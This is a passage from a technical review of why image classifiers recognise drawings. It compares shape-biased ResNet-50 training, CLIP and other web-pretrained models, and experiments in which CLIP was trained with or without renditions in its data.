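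| Modern recipe, timm B1K | 0.19 | 79.16% | 43.04% | 31.22% | 0.39 |
| DINO, a contrastive method | 0.18 | 75.28% | 30.17% | 18.75% | 0.25 |

The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has almost the same shape bias as the one trained with noise, but its accuracy on sketches is 12.6 percentage points higher. Five networks have a shape bias of 0.18, and their accuracy on sketches ranges from 18.75% to 30.40%.

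The network trained with B1K, a recipe from the software library timm, is the clearest evidence that a network can do well on sketches without a high shape bias. It beats the network trained only on stylized images by 1.1 points on sketches and by 19 points on photographs. Its low shape-bias score means that it usually classifies by texture when shape and texture conflict, not that it ignores shape.

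Part of B1K's gain on sketches probably comes from better classification in general. B1K is 3.0 points more accurate on photographs than the ordinary network. If sketch accuracy rose with photograph accuracy at the same rate as it does from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, B1K would gain about 6.8 points on sketches, and its actual gain is 7.1. This rate is only a rough guide, though, because the torchvision recipe gained less than half of what the rate would give on sketches.

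Its augmentation may also have helped. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, timm's B recipe includes RandAugment, which applies random operations such as shifting colours, reducing the number of colour levels and inverting bright pixels. These operations may help with sketches without raising shape bias much, as colour distortion did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

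### The inverted U in adversarial training

The adversarially trained networks differ mainly in their attack budget, the largest change the attacker may make to a training image. An L2 budget limits the total change over all pixels (the square root of the sum of squared changes), while an L∞ budget limits the change to any one pixel.

As the L2 budget grows from zero to its maximum, shape bias rises from 0.21 to 0.69. Accuracy on sketches rises from 23.50% to 25.31% at a shape bias of 0.34, then falls to 17.24%. The rise is larger on ImageNet-R, where accuracy peaks at 40.96% in a network with an L∞ budget and a shape bias of 0.45.

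Much of the later fall in accuracy on sketches seems to reflect a general loss of accuracy. In all 15 networks, accuracy on sketches is between 31% and 34% of accuracy on photographs, although the most shape-biased network has more than three times the shape bias of the least. Adversarial training therefore raised shape bias, but how well recognition carried over from photographs to sketches changed little. Similarly, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that adversarial training raised the cue-conflict score but did not make networks better at recognising shapes shown without texture.

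Gavrikov and Keuper point out that the 15 networks share all training settings except those of the attack. The networks are therefore weaker evidence than 15 networks with more varied training would be.

### Dividing by accuracy on photographs

Dividing accuracy on sketches by accuracy on photographs changes the ranking of the 48 networks. The network trained only on stylized images moves from sixth place to first. B1K drops from second to fifth, and DeepAugment with AugMix drops from first to second.

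Plain accuracy is the better ranking for labeling drawings, because it measures how many labels are correct. The ratio shows how much of a network's accuracy on photographs carries over to sketches, so it bears more directly on the texture explanation. But a network can improve its ratio by getting worse at photographs. The ordinary network would also reach 0.50 if its accuracy fell to 48% on photographs and stayed the same on sketches.

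Effective robustness deals with this better because it compares a network with ordinary networks that have the same accuracy on photographs. The ratio has a further problem on ImageNet-R, where it compares accuracy on 200 classes with accuracy on 1,000.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Beyond accuracy*, a comparison of 326 models, divides accuracy on each of five tests (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, stylized images, edge drawings and silhouettes) by accuracy on photographs, and combines the results into one measure of relative robustness. Across 11 pairs of models, adversarial training raised average shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72. Average relative robustness rose from 0.60 to 0.63, not a statistically significant change, while accuracy on photographs fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Multiplying relative robustness by accuracy on photographs gives a rough absolute accuracy on the five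 tests of 0.49 without adversarial training and 0.47 with it, so the adversarially trained models probably recognised slightly fewer of the unusual images.

Across all its models, *Beyond accuracy* also finds a positive correlation between shape bias and relative robustness. This is hard to interpret because the models differ in architecture and in the amount and kind of training data. Some were trained on huge collections of web images, which could raise both measures. Varying the architecture can even reverse a correlation. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found, as Gavrikov and Keuper had, that ResNet-50s with a higher shape bias were less accurate on photographs. But among models with different architectures and similar training, it found that those with a higher shape bias were more accurate.

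Differences in evaluation may matter too. *Beyond accuracy* reports that timm's A1 recipe lowered average relative robustness on the five tests from 0.52 to 0.31 across 19 architectures. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.4 on ImageNet-R. The two studies' results differ even more for damaged photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones. A1 models kept only 6% of their normal accuracy in the first study, while the A1 network in the second classified 51% of such photographs correctly. A gap that large probably comes from how the images were processed, not from the choice of architectures.

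### Ordinary accuracy as a confounder

Shape bias could help networks recognize sketches even though its correlation with accuracy on sketches is near zero. Among the 33 networks without adversarial training, accuracy on photographs correlates at −0.67 with shape bias and at 0.51 with accuracy on sketches. Shape-biased networks therefore tend to be weaker classifiers, which should lower their accuracy on sketches regardless of shape bias's own effect.

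A partial correlation adjusts for this. With x for shape bias, y for accuracy on sketches and z for accuracy on photographs, it is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Substituting 0.08, −0.67 and 0.51 gives 0.66, and the same calculation for ImageNet-R gives 0.75. So among networks with similar accuracy on photographs, those with a higher shape bias tend to recognise more drawings and other renditions. This is the strongest support for the shape explanation in the 48-network comparison.

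The ten modern training recipes explain much of the difference between the two results for sketches, because they produce networks with low shape bias that are accurate on both photographs and sketches. Without them, the plain correlation between shape bias and sketch accuracy rises from 0.08 to 0.57. Shape bias may therefore predict sketch accuracy fairly well among methods that mainly alter the training images, but poorly once better general training is included.

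The adjustment can also make a method look better than it is. It treats accuracy on photographs as a separate influence, but a method that suppresses texture may itself lower that accuracy. The adjustment then discounts a loss that the method caused.

The adjusted correlation also does not show that shape bias causes better sketch recognition. The network trained only on stylized images and the one with the second-largest L2 budget have similar accuracy on photographs (60.18% and 62.83%), and both have a high shape bias (0.81 and 0.65), but the first recognises 30.09% of sketches and the second 20.93%. That gap seems too large to come from their difference in shape bias, and the first network's familiarity with art is one possible reason for it. The network trained with noise and one trained with MoCo, a contrastive method, have shape biases of 0.51 and 0.30, yet their accuracies are similar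 on photographs (67.22% and 68.91%) and almost equal on sketches (19.99% and 20.48%).

### Many changes at once

Finished models usually differ in more than one part of their training. Moving from timm's A3 recipe to A1 raises shape bias from 0.13 to 0.21 and accuracy on sketches from 24.61% to 29.22%. But according to the settings listed in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, A1 also trains for 600 passes through the data instead of 100 and adds several techniques against overfitting. Any of these changes, rather than the higher shape bias, could have improved recognition of sketches.

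Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, compared models that differed less from one another. They trained 39 ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, each with one kind of augmentation, such as blur, rotation or a change in brightness. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on a group of five tests (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized images and cue-conflict images) but fell on noisy and otherwise damaged photographs. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, likewise found that a higher shape bias did not necessarily make classifiers more robust to damaged photographs.

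The rise on the five tests is partly automatic, because they include the cue-conflict images used to calculate shape bias. A network that gives more shape answers on those images raises both its shape bias and its score on the five tests, even if it recognises no more sketches.

One of the better augmentations in this study, shifting the training photographs sideways, leaves textures such as fur and feathers intact. It raised average accuracy on the five tests from 28.92% to 33.19%. Golpayegani and colleagues suggest that it helps because objects in ImageNet are usually near the centre of the picture. The extra training images may also have helped, since each augmented training set was twice the size of the original.

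These comparisons also include few networks with a high shape bias. Only eight of Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 score above 0.5, and five of those had adversarial training. The highest score is 0.81, well below the human score of 0.96. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about how well a network with human-level shape bias and normal accuracy on photographs would recognise drawings.

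## How web-pretrained models perform on drawings, and how large the gains are

The 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper compared learned only from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs or altered copies of them. Web-pretrained models first learn from a much larger and more varied collection, which usually includes drawings and paintings as well as photographs. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

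### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP learned from 400 million images, each paired with text that accompanied it online. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another, the text encoder, turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI's *CLIP*, a summary for general readers, describes the training task as picking which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts belongs to a given image. Training adjusts the encoders so that an image's list becomes more similar to that of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts.

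To classify a picture, CLIP needs only the names of the classes. Someone writes a short description of each, such as "a photo of a tricycle", and the text encoder converts it. With f(x) for the image's list, t_c for the list that describes class c, and cos for the cosine similarity between two lists, the probability of class c is

p(c | x) = exp(cos(f(x), t_c) / γ) / Σ exp(cos(f(x), t_k) / γ),

where the sum runs over all classes k, and γ is a learned number that controls how strongly CLIP favours the best match. This is called zero-shot classification, because it uses no labelled examples of the classes. The wording of the descriptions can affect accuracy, and OpenAI sometimes had to find good wordings by trial and error.

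### Results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

In 2021, the best CLIP model recognised 88.9% of the images in ImageNet-R and 60.2% of those in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 36.2% and 24.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. OpenAI found that zero-shot CLIP only matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, so better classification in general cannot explain the 36-point lead on sketches.

A smaller CLIP model shows this even more clearly. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer that divides images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The model recognised 66.7% of ImageNet photographs, about 9 percentage points fewer than ResNet-50, but 46.1% of sketches, 22 points more than ResNet-50.

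Training on photographs can reduce this advantage. OpenAI's researchers fitted a new classifier to the image encoder's output, using labelled ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose by almost 10 points on photographs but fell from 88.9% to 84.2% on ImageNet-R and from 60.2% to 57.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. The image encoder did not change, so the new classifier probably gave more weight to features that work well on photographs but less well on drawings.

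*DINOv3* (2025) tested newer models in a similar way. The researchers left each pretrained network unchanged and trained only a final layer on ImageNet photographs:

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder (Meta) | images and text | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (Google) | images and text | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% |
| DINOv3 (Meta) | images only | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% |
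| DINOv2 (Meta) | images only | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | images and text | 87.9% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
| Franca | images only | 84.8% | 67.6% | 49.5% |

The top three models score about 14 points higher on sketches than CLIP did with its fitted classifier. They still score about 17 points lower on sketches than on photographs, though some of that gap may be unavoidable. Some models whose whole network was fine-tuned have scored higher on ImageNet-Sketch.

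Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on photographs predicts its accuracy on sketches well. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and DINOv3 has 7 billion. They are within half a point of each other on photographs, but DINOv3 is 7 points better on sketches. Franca is less than 4 points behind DINOv3 on photographs but almost 22 points behind on sketches.

DINOv3's results also show that a model can do well on drawings without learning from captions. Language seems to add little without web images. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of the classes to guide a network trained on a small version of ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose only from 10.6% to 15.0%.

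### Adjusting CLIP during the test

Some methods adjust CLIP while it classifies the test images, without using their labels. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 of them on ViT-B/16. OnZeta did best on ImageNet-Sketch, raising accuracy from 46.1% to 52.1%. It uses CLIP's predictions so far to estimate how common each class is. This may help because CLIP predicts some classes too often on drawings, whereas the test set has roughly the same number of images in each class.

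TPS makes altered copies of each test image, keeps those that CLIP classifies most confidently, and shifts the numerical descriptions of the classes to make the prediction more certain. It was best on ImageNet-R, where it raised accuracy from 74.0% to 79.3%.

Neither method changes the image encoder, so CLIP's features already contained the information needed for these gains of 5 to 6 points. Adjustment can also reduce accuracy. BCA, which updates its estimates of what each class looks like and how common it is, lowered it on sketches from 46.1% to 35.8%.

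### Gains from shape-oriented training and from pretraining

The table compares these results with the best shape-oriented training in Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements. Gains are in percentage points over the ordinary ResNet-50.

| Model and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R (gain) | ImageNet-Sketch (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary images | 74.6% | 41.6% (+5.4) | 29.7% (+5.6) |
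| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 46.8% (+10.6) | 32.6% (+8.5) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 66.7% | 74.0% (+37.8) | 46.1% (+22.0) |
| Best CLIP model of 2021, zero-shot | about 76% | 88.9% (+52.7) | 60.2% (+36.1) |
| DINOv3, final layer trained on ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% (+54.9) | 71.3% (+47.2) |
| Perception Encoder, final layer trained on ImageNet | 89.3% | 92.2% (+56.0) | 71.9% (+47.8) |

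On sketches, the best 2021 CLIP model's gain is about four times the largest gain from shape-oriented training, and on ImageNet-R it is about five times.

These models differ in more than their pretraining. ResNet-50 is a CNN with about 25 million parameters, while the others are vision transformers, and DINOv3 is almost 300 times as large. Gavrikov and Keuper used images 224 pixels wide, whereas the tests in *DINOv3* used 448 or 512 pixels, which may preserve thin lines better. The newer models also trained for much longer, on far more images.

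Architecture alone probably does not explain CLIP's lead. In experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, the smallest vision transformer recognised 33.2% of sketches before any shape-oriented training, 9 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP's ViT-B/16 is 13 points ahead of that transformer, a larger gap than the 8.5 points that DeepAugment and AugMix added to ResNet-50.

In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) paired each of six pretrained models, including CLIP, with a student network that had the same architecture but random initial weights. They trained each student to reproduce its teacher's internal representation of each training image. They then trained a final layer on each teacher and student and measured effective robustness.

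The students performed about as well as their teachers on ordinary test images, but on five shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the average gap in effective robustness between standard models and the pretrained teachers. The remaining half can't come from architecture, which students and teachers shared, or from a lack of good features for the students to imitate. These results are averaged over several kinds of shift, so the proportion for drawings alone could be different.

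### Whether pretraining works by raising shape bias

Web pretraining could still support the shape explanation if it makes models rely more on shape. Gavrikov and Keuper note that in earlier studies, shape bias and performance on unfamiliar images both rose with the amount of pretraining data. But they also examined a ResNet-50 whose training included 100 million additional images from YFCC-100M, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It generally performed better than the ordinary network, but its shape bias was the same, at 0.21.

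This comparison is useful because the architecture is the same and the amount of data differs greatly. It shows that more data can improve a network without changing its shape bias. It is weaker evidence about drawings, because Gavrikov and Keuper describe the improvement only in general terms and give no separate accuracy for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Flickr images are mostly photographs, so a more varied collection might affect shape bias differently.

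Networks trained only on ImageNet have not achieved comparable results, even with high shape bias. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images alone has a shape bias of 0.81. CLIP's ViT-B/16 is only 6.5 points better than it on photographs, but 16 points better on sketches. Even if CLIP's shape bias were as high as a human's, something else would probably have to explain much of that difference.

CLIP also has trouble with some simple line images. According to OpenAI, zero-shot CLIP recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, compared with 99.75% for people. Digits have almost no texture and only ten classes, so they should have been easy if CLIP did well on sketches because it had learned to use shape in any kind of image. OpenAI cites this result as an example of CLIP's poor performance on images unlike those in its training data.

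CLIP shows a similar gap between careful sketches and quick doodles. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tested a CLIP ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, on DomainNet, a dataset with the same classes in six styles. The model recognised 57.9% of the sketches but 12.1% of the doodles. As with the doodles in Im4Sketch, unfamiliarity is probably not the only reason for the low doodle score. Still, pretraining did not teach CLIP to recognise line drawings in general.

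Texture may also be only one of several features of photographs that cause trouble on drawings. Zhang and colleagues propose another mechanism, which they call feature contamination. In their mathematical model, each image x belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and is a sum of features:

x = Σ_core y · zⱼ · mⱼ + Σ_background zⱼ · mⱼ.

Here mⱼ is a feature and zⱼ its strength. The core features change sign with the class, so they identify it. The background features have the same distribution in both classes, so they give no information about the class. All the strengths are positive or zero in the training images. In the test images, the background strengths become negative, while the core features follow the same pattern as in training.

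A network that used only the core features would do equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network, trained in the ordinary way, also learns the background features. Its neurons tend to respond more to one class than to the other. When a neuron strengthens its response to that class, it also learns the background in those images, even though the other class has the same background. The network then makes mistakes when the background changes.

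Unlike the texture explanation, feature contamination can involve features that do not help identify the class. For example, a network could come to respond to photographic lighting simply because it is in every training image, and then make errors on line drawings, which lack it. Training on both photographs and drawings might reduce this problem without making the network prefer shape over texture. Zhang and colleagues did not test this idea on drawings specifically, and their proof applies only to a much simpler network than CLIP.

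### PACS is close to its ceiling

Web-pretrained models leave little room for improvement on PACS. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, that was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Without training on PACS, it averaged 97.0% accuracy over the four domains. The average was 85.7% for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tuned ResNet-50, which was trained on the other three domains before being tested on each one.

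To estimate an upper bound, Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on images from all four domains, including the test domain, and it reached 97.2%. The best method that did not train on the test domain also reached 97.2%. A new domain generalization method that starts from a model like this can therefore hardly show a benefit on PACS.

Ordinary fine-tuning on three domains lowered the average from 97.0% to 85.2%, about the level of the tuned ResNet-50. The model apparently lost much of what it had learned in pretraining. To prevent this, the best method combines MIRO, which keeps the model's internal features close to those of the original CLIP, with MPA, which averages the model's weights over the course of training. It scores 12 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.2 points higher than the model before fine-tuning.

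To see where fine-tuning adds something new, Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images by how well pretraining had matched them to their labels. They measured this match with an alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of an image and its embedding of a phrase naming the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog".

They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and images that scored above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. Of the rest, they counted those below 0.21 as poorly aligned. They chose this threshold by looking at where accuracy began to rise.

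| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | All PACS images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 97.0% | 98.5% | 81.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.2% | 87.1% | 76.9% |
| MIRO with MPA | 97.2% | 98.1% | 87.8% |
| Fine-tuning on all four domains | 97.2% | 97.8% | 92.9% |

Zero-shot accuracy is low on poorly aligned images partly because CLIP chooses the class whose description is most similar to the image, so an image with low similarity to its correct class is more likely to be mislabeled. The results after fine-tuning are more informative, because the researchers calculated the scores before fine-tuning. MIRO with MPA gained 6.4 points on the poorly aligned images, so it learned something useful from the other domains. But it remained 5 points below the model that had trained on the test domain, while on well-aligned images it was slightly better than that model.

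Teterwak and colleagues found that the best average accuracy across five datasets was 57.2% on poorly aligned images and 84.7% on well-aligned ones. They conclude that current methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

Teterwak and colleagues also searched OpenCLIP's training data for the image most similar to each test image. This similarity predicted accuracy after fine-tuning only weakly, whereas the alignment score predicted it strongly. Similar pictures in the training data were apparently not enough if the model had not learned to connect them with the right label. The alignment score doesn't explain why the model had learned some connections better than others, and they make no assumption about this.

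Artistic style only partly explains poor alignment. In four of the five datasets, images in which the object was larger tended to have higher alignment scores. For example, some poorly aligned photographs of cars mainly showed historic buildings. Clip art in DomainNet was mostly well aligned, which the researchers attribute to how common clip art is on the web.

Some photographs are much harder for the model than drawings. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera pictures, zero-shot accuracy was only 33.2%, although these images contain real fur. Fine-tuning that included the test location raised accuracy to 92.4%, so most of the animals were recognisable. The classes differ from those in PACS, but the result suggests that broad pretraining helps most with kinds of image that are common online, whether or not they have natural texture.

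### Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet

Son and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet as the average of two scores, one for the appearance of the images and one for the class names. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to do relative to zero-shot CLIP, with a correlation of −0.76.

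How unfamiliar the images looked was a poor predictor of the damage, with a correlation of only −0.10 for the appearance score alone, compared with −0.61 for the class names alone. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may therefore harm recognition of drawings of ImageNet's own classes less than recognition of new classes. OpenAI's fitted classifier lost only 2.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which is consistent with this, though its encoder did not change.

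Son and colleagues also tried fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder to ignore style, much as SagNet does with ResNets, but this gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that removing all information about style also destroys useful features from pretraining. Their own method, CLIP-DCA, uses 4,096 generated images in 512 styles to teach the encoder to recognise style, but trains the classifier to ignore it. CLIP-DCA did better than existing methods on the datasets least like ImageNet.

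In another experiment, they tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet, as a substitute for training a new model without them. They trained the encoder until a small classifier could no longer tell DomainNet images from random noise. To preserve CLIP's other abilities, they trained it at the same time on 595,000 ordinary image-caption pairs. For comparison, they trained another copy on those pairs alone:

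| Test images | Original CLIP | Captions only | Captions and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet paintings | 54.4% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7% | 56.8% | 52.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Forgetting lowered accuracy on DomainNet sketches by almost 12 points but on ImageNet-Sketch by less than 1, so the model had not lost its general ability to recognise drawings. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on ImageNet-R and by 3.2 on ImageNet photographs. Much of the ImageNet-R loss may therefore come from general damage to the model.

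## Experiments that remove or add drawings in the pretraining data

CLIP differs from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in its use of captions, its training task, and the number and kinds of its training images. Any of these differences could explain why CLIP recognizes drawings better. Researchers have trained new models, varying one or two of them at a time, to find out which ones matter.

### Captions, training task and dataset size

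Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. These were the size of the training set, the kinds of image in it, the captions, the text descriptions that CLIP uses to classify test images, and the contrastive loss in CLIP's matching task. They compared models by effective robustness, which gives a model no credit for simply being a better classifier.

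A test of the role of captions used 463,622 labeled ImageNet photographs whose original titles, descriptions and tags had been recovered from Flickr. One ResNet-50 learned to match the photographs with their text, as CLIP does, and another learned to predict their class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the two models had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP.

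This experiment is not very sensitive, because the best caption-trained network recognised only 31.5% of ImageNet photographs and 2.7% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Fang and colleagues therefore ran another on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone using SimCLR, which teaches a network to match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to label 1.7 million images, and trained an ordinary classifier on those. It recognised 35.7% of ImageNet photographs and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the same collection. The two had similar effective robustness, although the classifier's training used almost no language.

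The other possible causes did not explain the robustness any better. Training on ImageNet with contrastive methods produced little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different text descriptions, effective robustness rose only when ordinary accuracy fell, and the rise was no larger than mixing in random guesses would have produced. Taori and colleagues had already tested the effect of dataset size and found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

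Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kinds of image in its training data, but they did not identify which kinds. Web collections contain more varied photographs than ImageNet, as well as drawings and paintings. If the varied photographs alone explain the robustness, CLIP has learned to recognise objects in a way that carries over to drawings. If the robustness depends on the drawings, CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-Sketch mostly show that it can recognise a kind of picture it was trained on.

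### Removing close matches to the test images

Web data may contain the test images themselves. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, the public collection of captioned web images used to train OpenCLIP, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04% of them.

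Similarity here is the cosine similarity between CLIP's numerical descriptions of two images. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches whose closest match in LAION had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a match close to 1. This correlation is hard to interpret, because objects that people draw often, and in a standard way, may both have more matches online and be easier to recognise. Teterwak and colleagues found a much weaker relationship, but they measured accuracy after fine-tuning and used different test sets.

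Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the close matches and retrained CLIP. With s(t, x) for the similarity between test image t and training image x, they deleted a web image x if, for any test image t,

s(t, x) > max s(t, z),

where the maximum runs over all ImageNet training images z. Suppose the ImageNet photograph most similar to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6. The rule then deletes every web image with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6, which probably includes most other sketches of violins in the same style. Afterwards, the web data are no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

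They applied this to LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M with its many duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's photographs to the training data. The model was a CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.66% | 72.90% | 50.21% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 69.35% | 44.78% |
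| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 69.48% | 46.92% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 67.88% | 44.12% |

When CLIP was retrained without the images that closely matched ImageNet-Sketch, its accuracy on that test set fell by 5.4 percentage points. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would recognise only about 14% of the sketches, so the retrained CLIP still led by about 30 points. The close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's performance on sketches.

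The rule deletes sketches that resemble a test sketch but leaves sketches of other objects, so the researchers cautioned that CLIP might combine what it learns from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. They decided against removing all drawings because that would require an almost perfect classifier of image types and a decision about borderline cases such as tattoos.

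### Sorting web images into photographs and renditions

Some of the same researchers built such a classifier for a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. In it, Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish near-copies of test images from domain contamination, where the training data contains any images of the same kind as the test set. A model tested on sketches benefits from domain contamination if it has trained on other sketches, even if none closely resembles a test image.

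One researcher labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M by hand, using the same texture-based rule that the team applied to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A grainy or blurred photograph counted as natural if its texture was still visible, but a photograph counted as a rendition if editing had removed most of its texture. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them.

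The researchers trained several classifiers on these labels and chose the best one for finding natural images and the best one for finding renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold high enough that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation set had the right label. At that setting, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. Applied to LAION-200M, they produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, leaving out about 127 million.

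LAION-Natural probably still contains a little art. On a separate test sample, 95% of the images the classifier accepted as natural were natural, though most of the rest may be ambiguous images rather than drawings.

The researchers also used the classifiers to check the data from the earlier experiment. At least 7.9% of the original images, or about 16 million, were renditions. After the researchers removed close matches to all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions. The earlier experiment had therefore removed only about a quarter of the clearly identifiable renditions, and CLIP could still learn from the rest.

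### Photographs inside the rendition test sets

The test sets have the reverse problem. Some of their "renditions" are really photographs, so a model trained only on photographs can classify them correctly. Besides ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each style in DomainNet. They found 134 natural images among the infographics, 101 among the paintings, 48 among the clip art, 24 among the sketches and none among the doodles.

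They name ImageNet-R as one of the more contaminated test sets. Their classifiers, at the default settings, identified 9.75% of its images as natural, but the human labeller found only 22 in a sample of 1,000, or 2.2%. The human count is probably more reliable, which would make the contamination fairly small.

To clean the test sets, the researchers kept only images that the strict classifiers accepted. This left 34,564 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch and 15,847 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R. Most of the removed images were ambiguous images and renditions that the classifiers were unsure about, rather than photographs. Because the labels depend on texture, the cleaned ImageNet-R may contain fewer sculptures and other richly textured objects than the original.

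### Training with and without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images each. One set was LAION-Natural, two were LAION-Natural with some images replaced by renditions, and another was a random sample of LAION-200M. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five DomainNet styles).

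| Training images | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Renditions, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% | 21.98% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% | 40.48% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% | 41.46% |
| Random web sample | 36.99% | 39.58% | 40.66% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on cleaned renditions from 17.81% to 40.78% and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point. The number of images, the architecture and the training method stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that CLIP does well on drawings largely because its training data contains many of them.

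Cleaning the test sets lowered the score of the model trained on natural images by about 4 points but hardly changed the other scores, which made the difference clearer. Some of those 4 points presumably came from photographs in the original test sets, and some from the ambiguous images.

To compare models across dataset sizes, the researchers divided the accuracy of a CLIP model trained only on natural images by that of one trained on a random web sample of the same size. A ratio of 1 would mean that training only on natural images did not reduce accuracy. The ratio was about 1 or slightly higher on cleaned sets of natural images, but about 0.4 on most cleaned sets of renditions. The averages in the table give a slightly higher ratio for renditions, 17.81 / 39.58 = 0.45, and the original test sets give 0.54.

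The ratio was nearly the same for training sets of 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images. If CLIP gradually learned to recognise drawings from large numbers of varied photographs, the ratio should have risen with the size of the training set. It may still rise with much larger sets, such as the 400 million images OpenAI used, about seven times as many as the largest set here.

The results for effective robustness were similar. On shifted photographs, such as objects seen from unusual angles, models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural models were much closer to ImageNet-trained ResNets. This makes Fang and colleagues' conclusion more specific. Varied photographs seem to be enough for robustness to shifts in photographs, but most of the robustness to drawings requires training on drawings or similar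 images.

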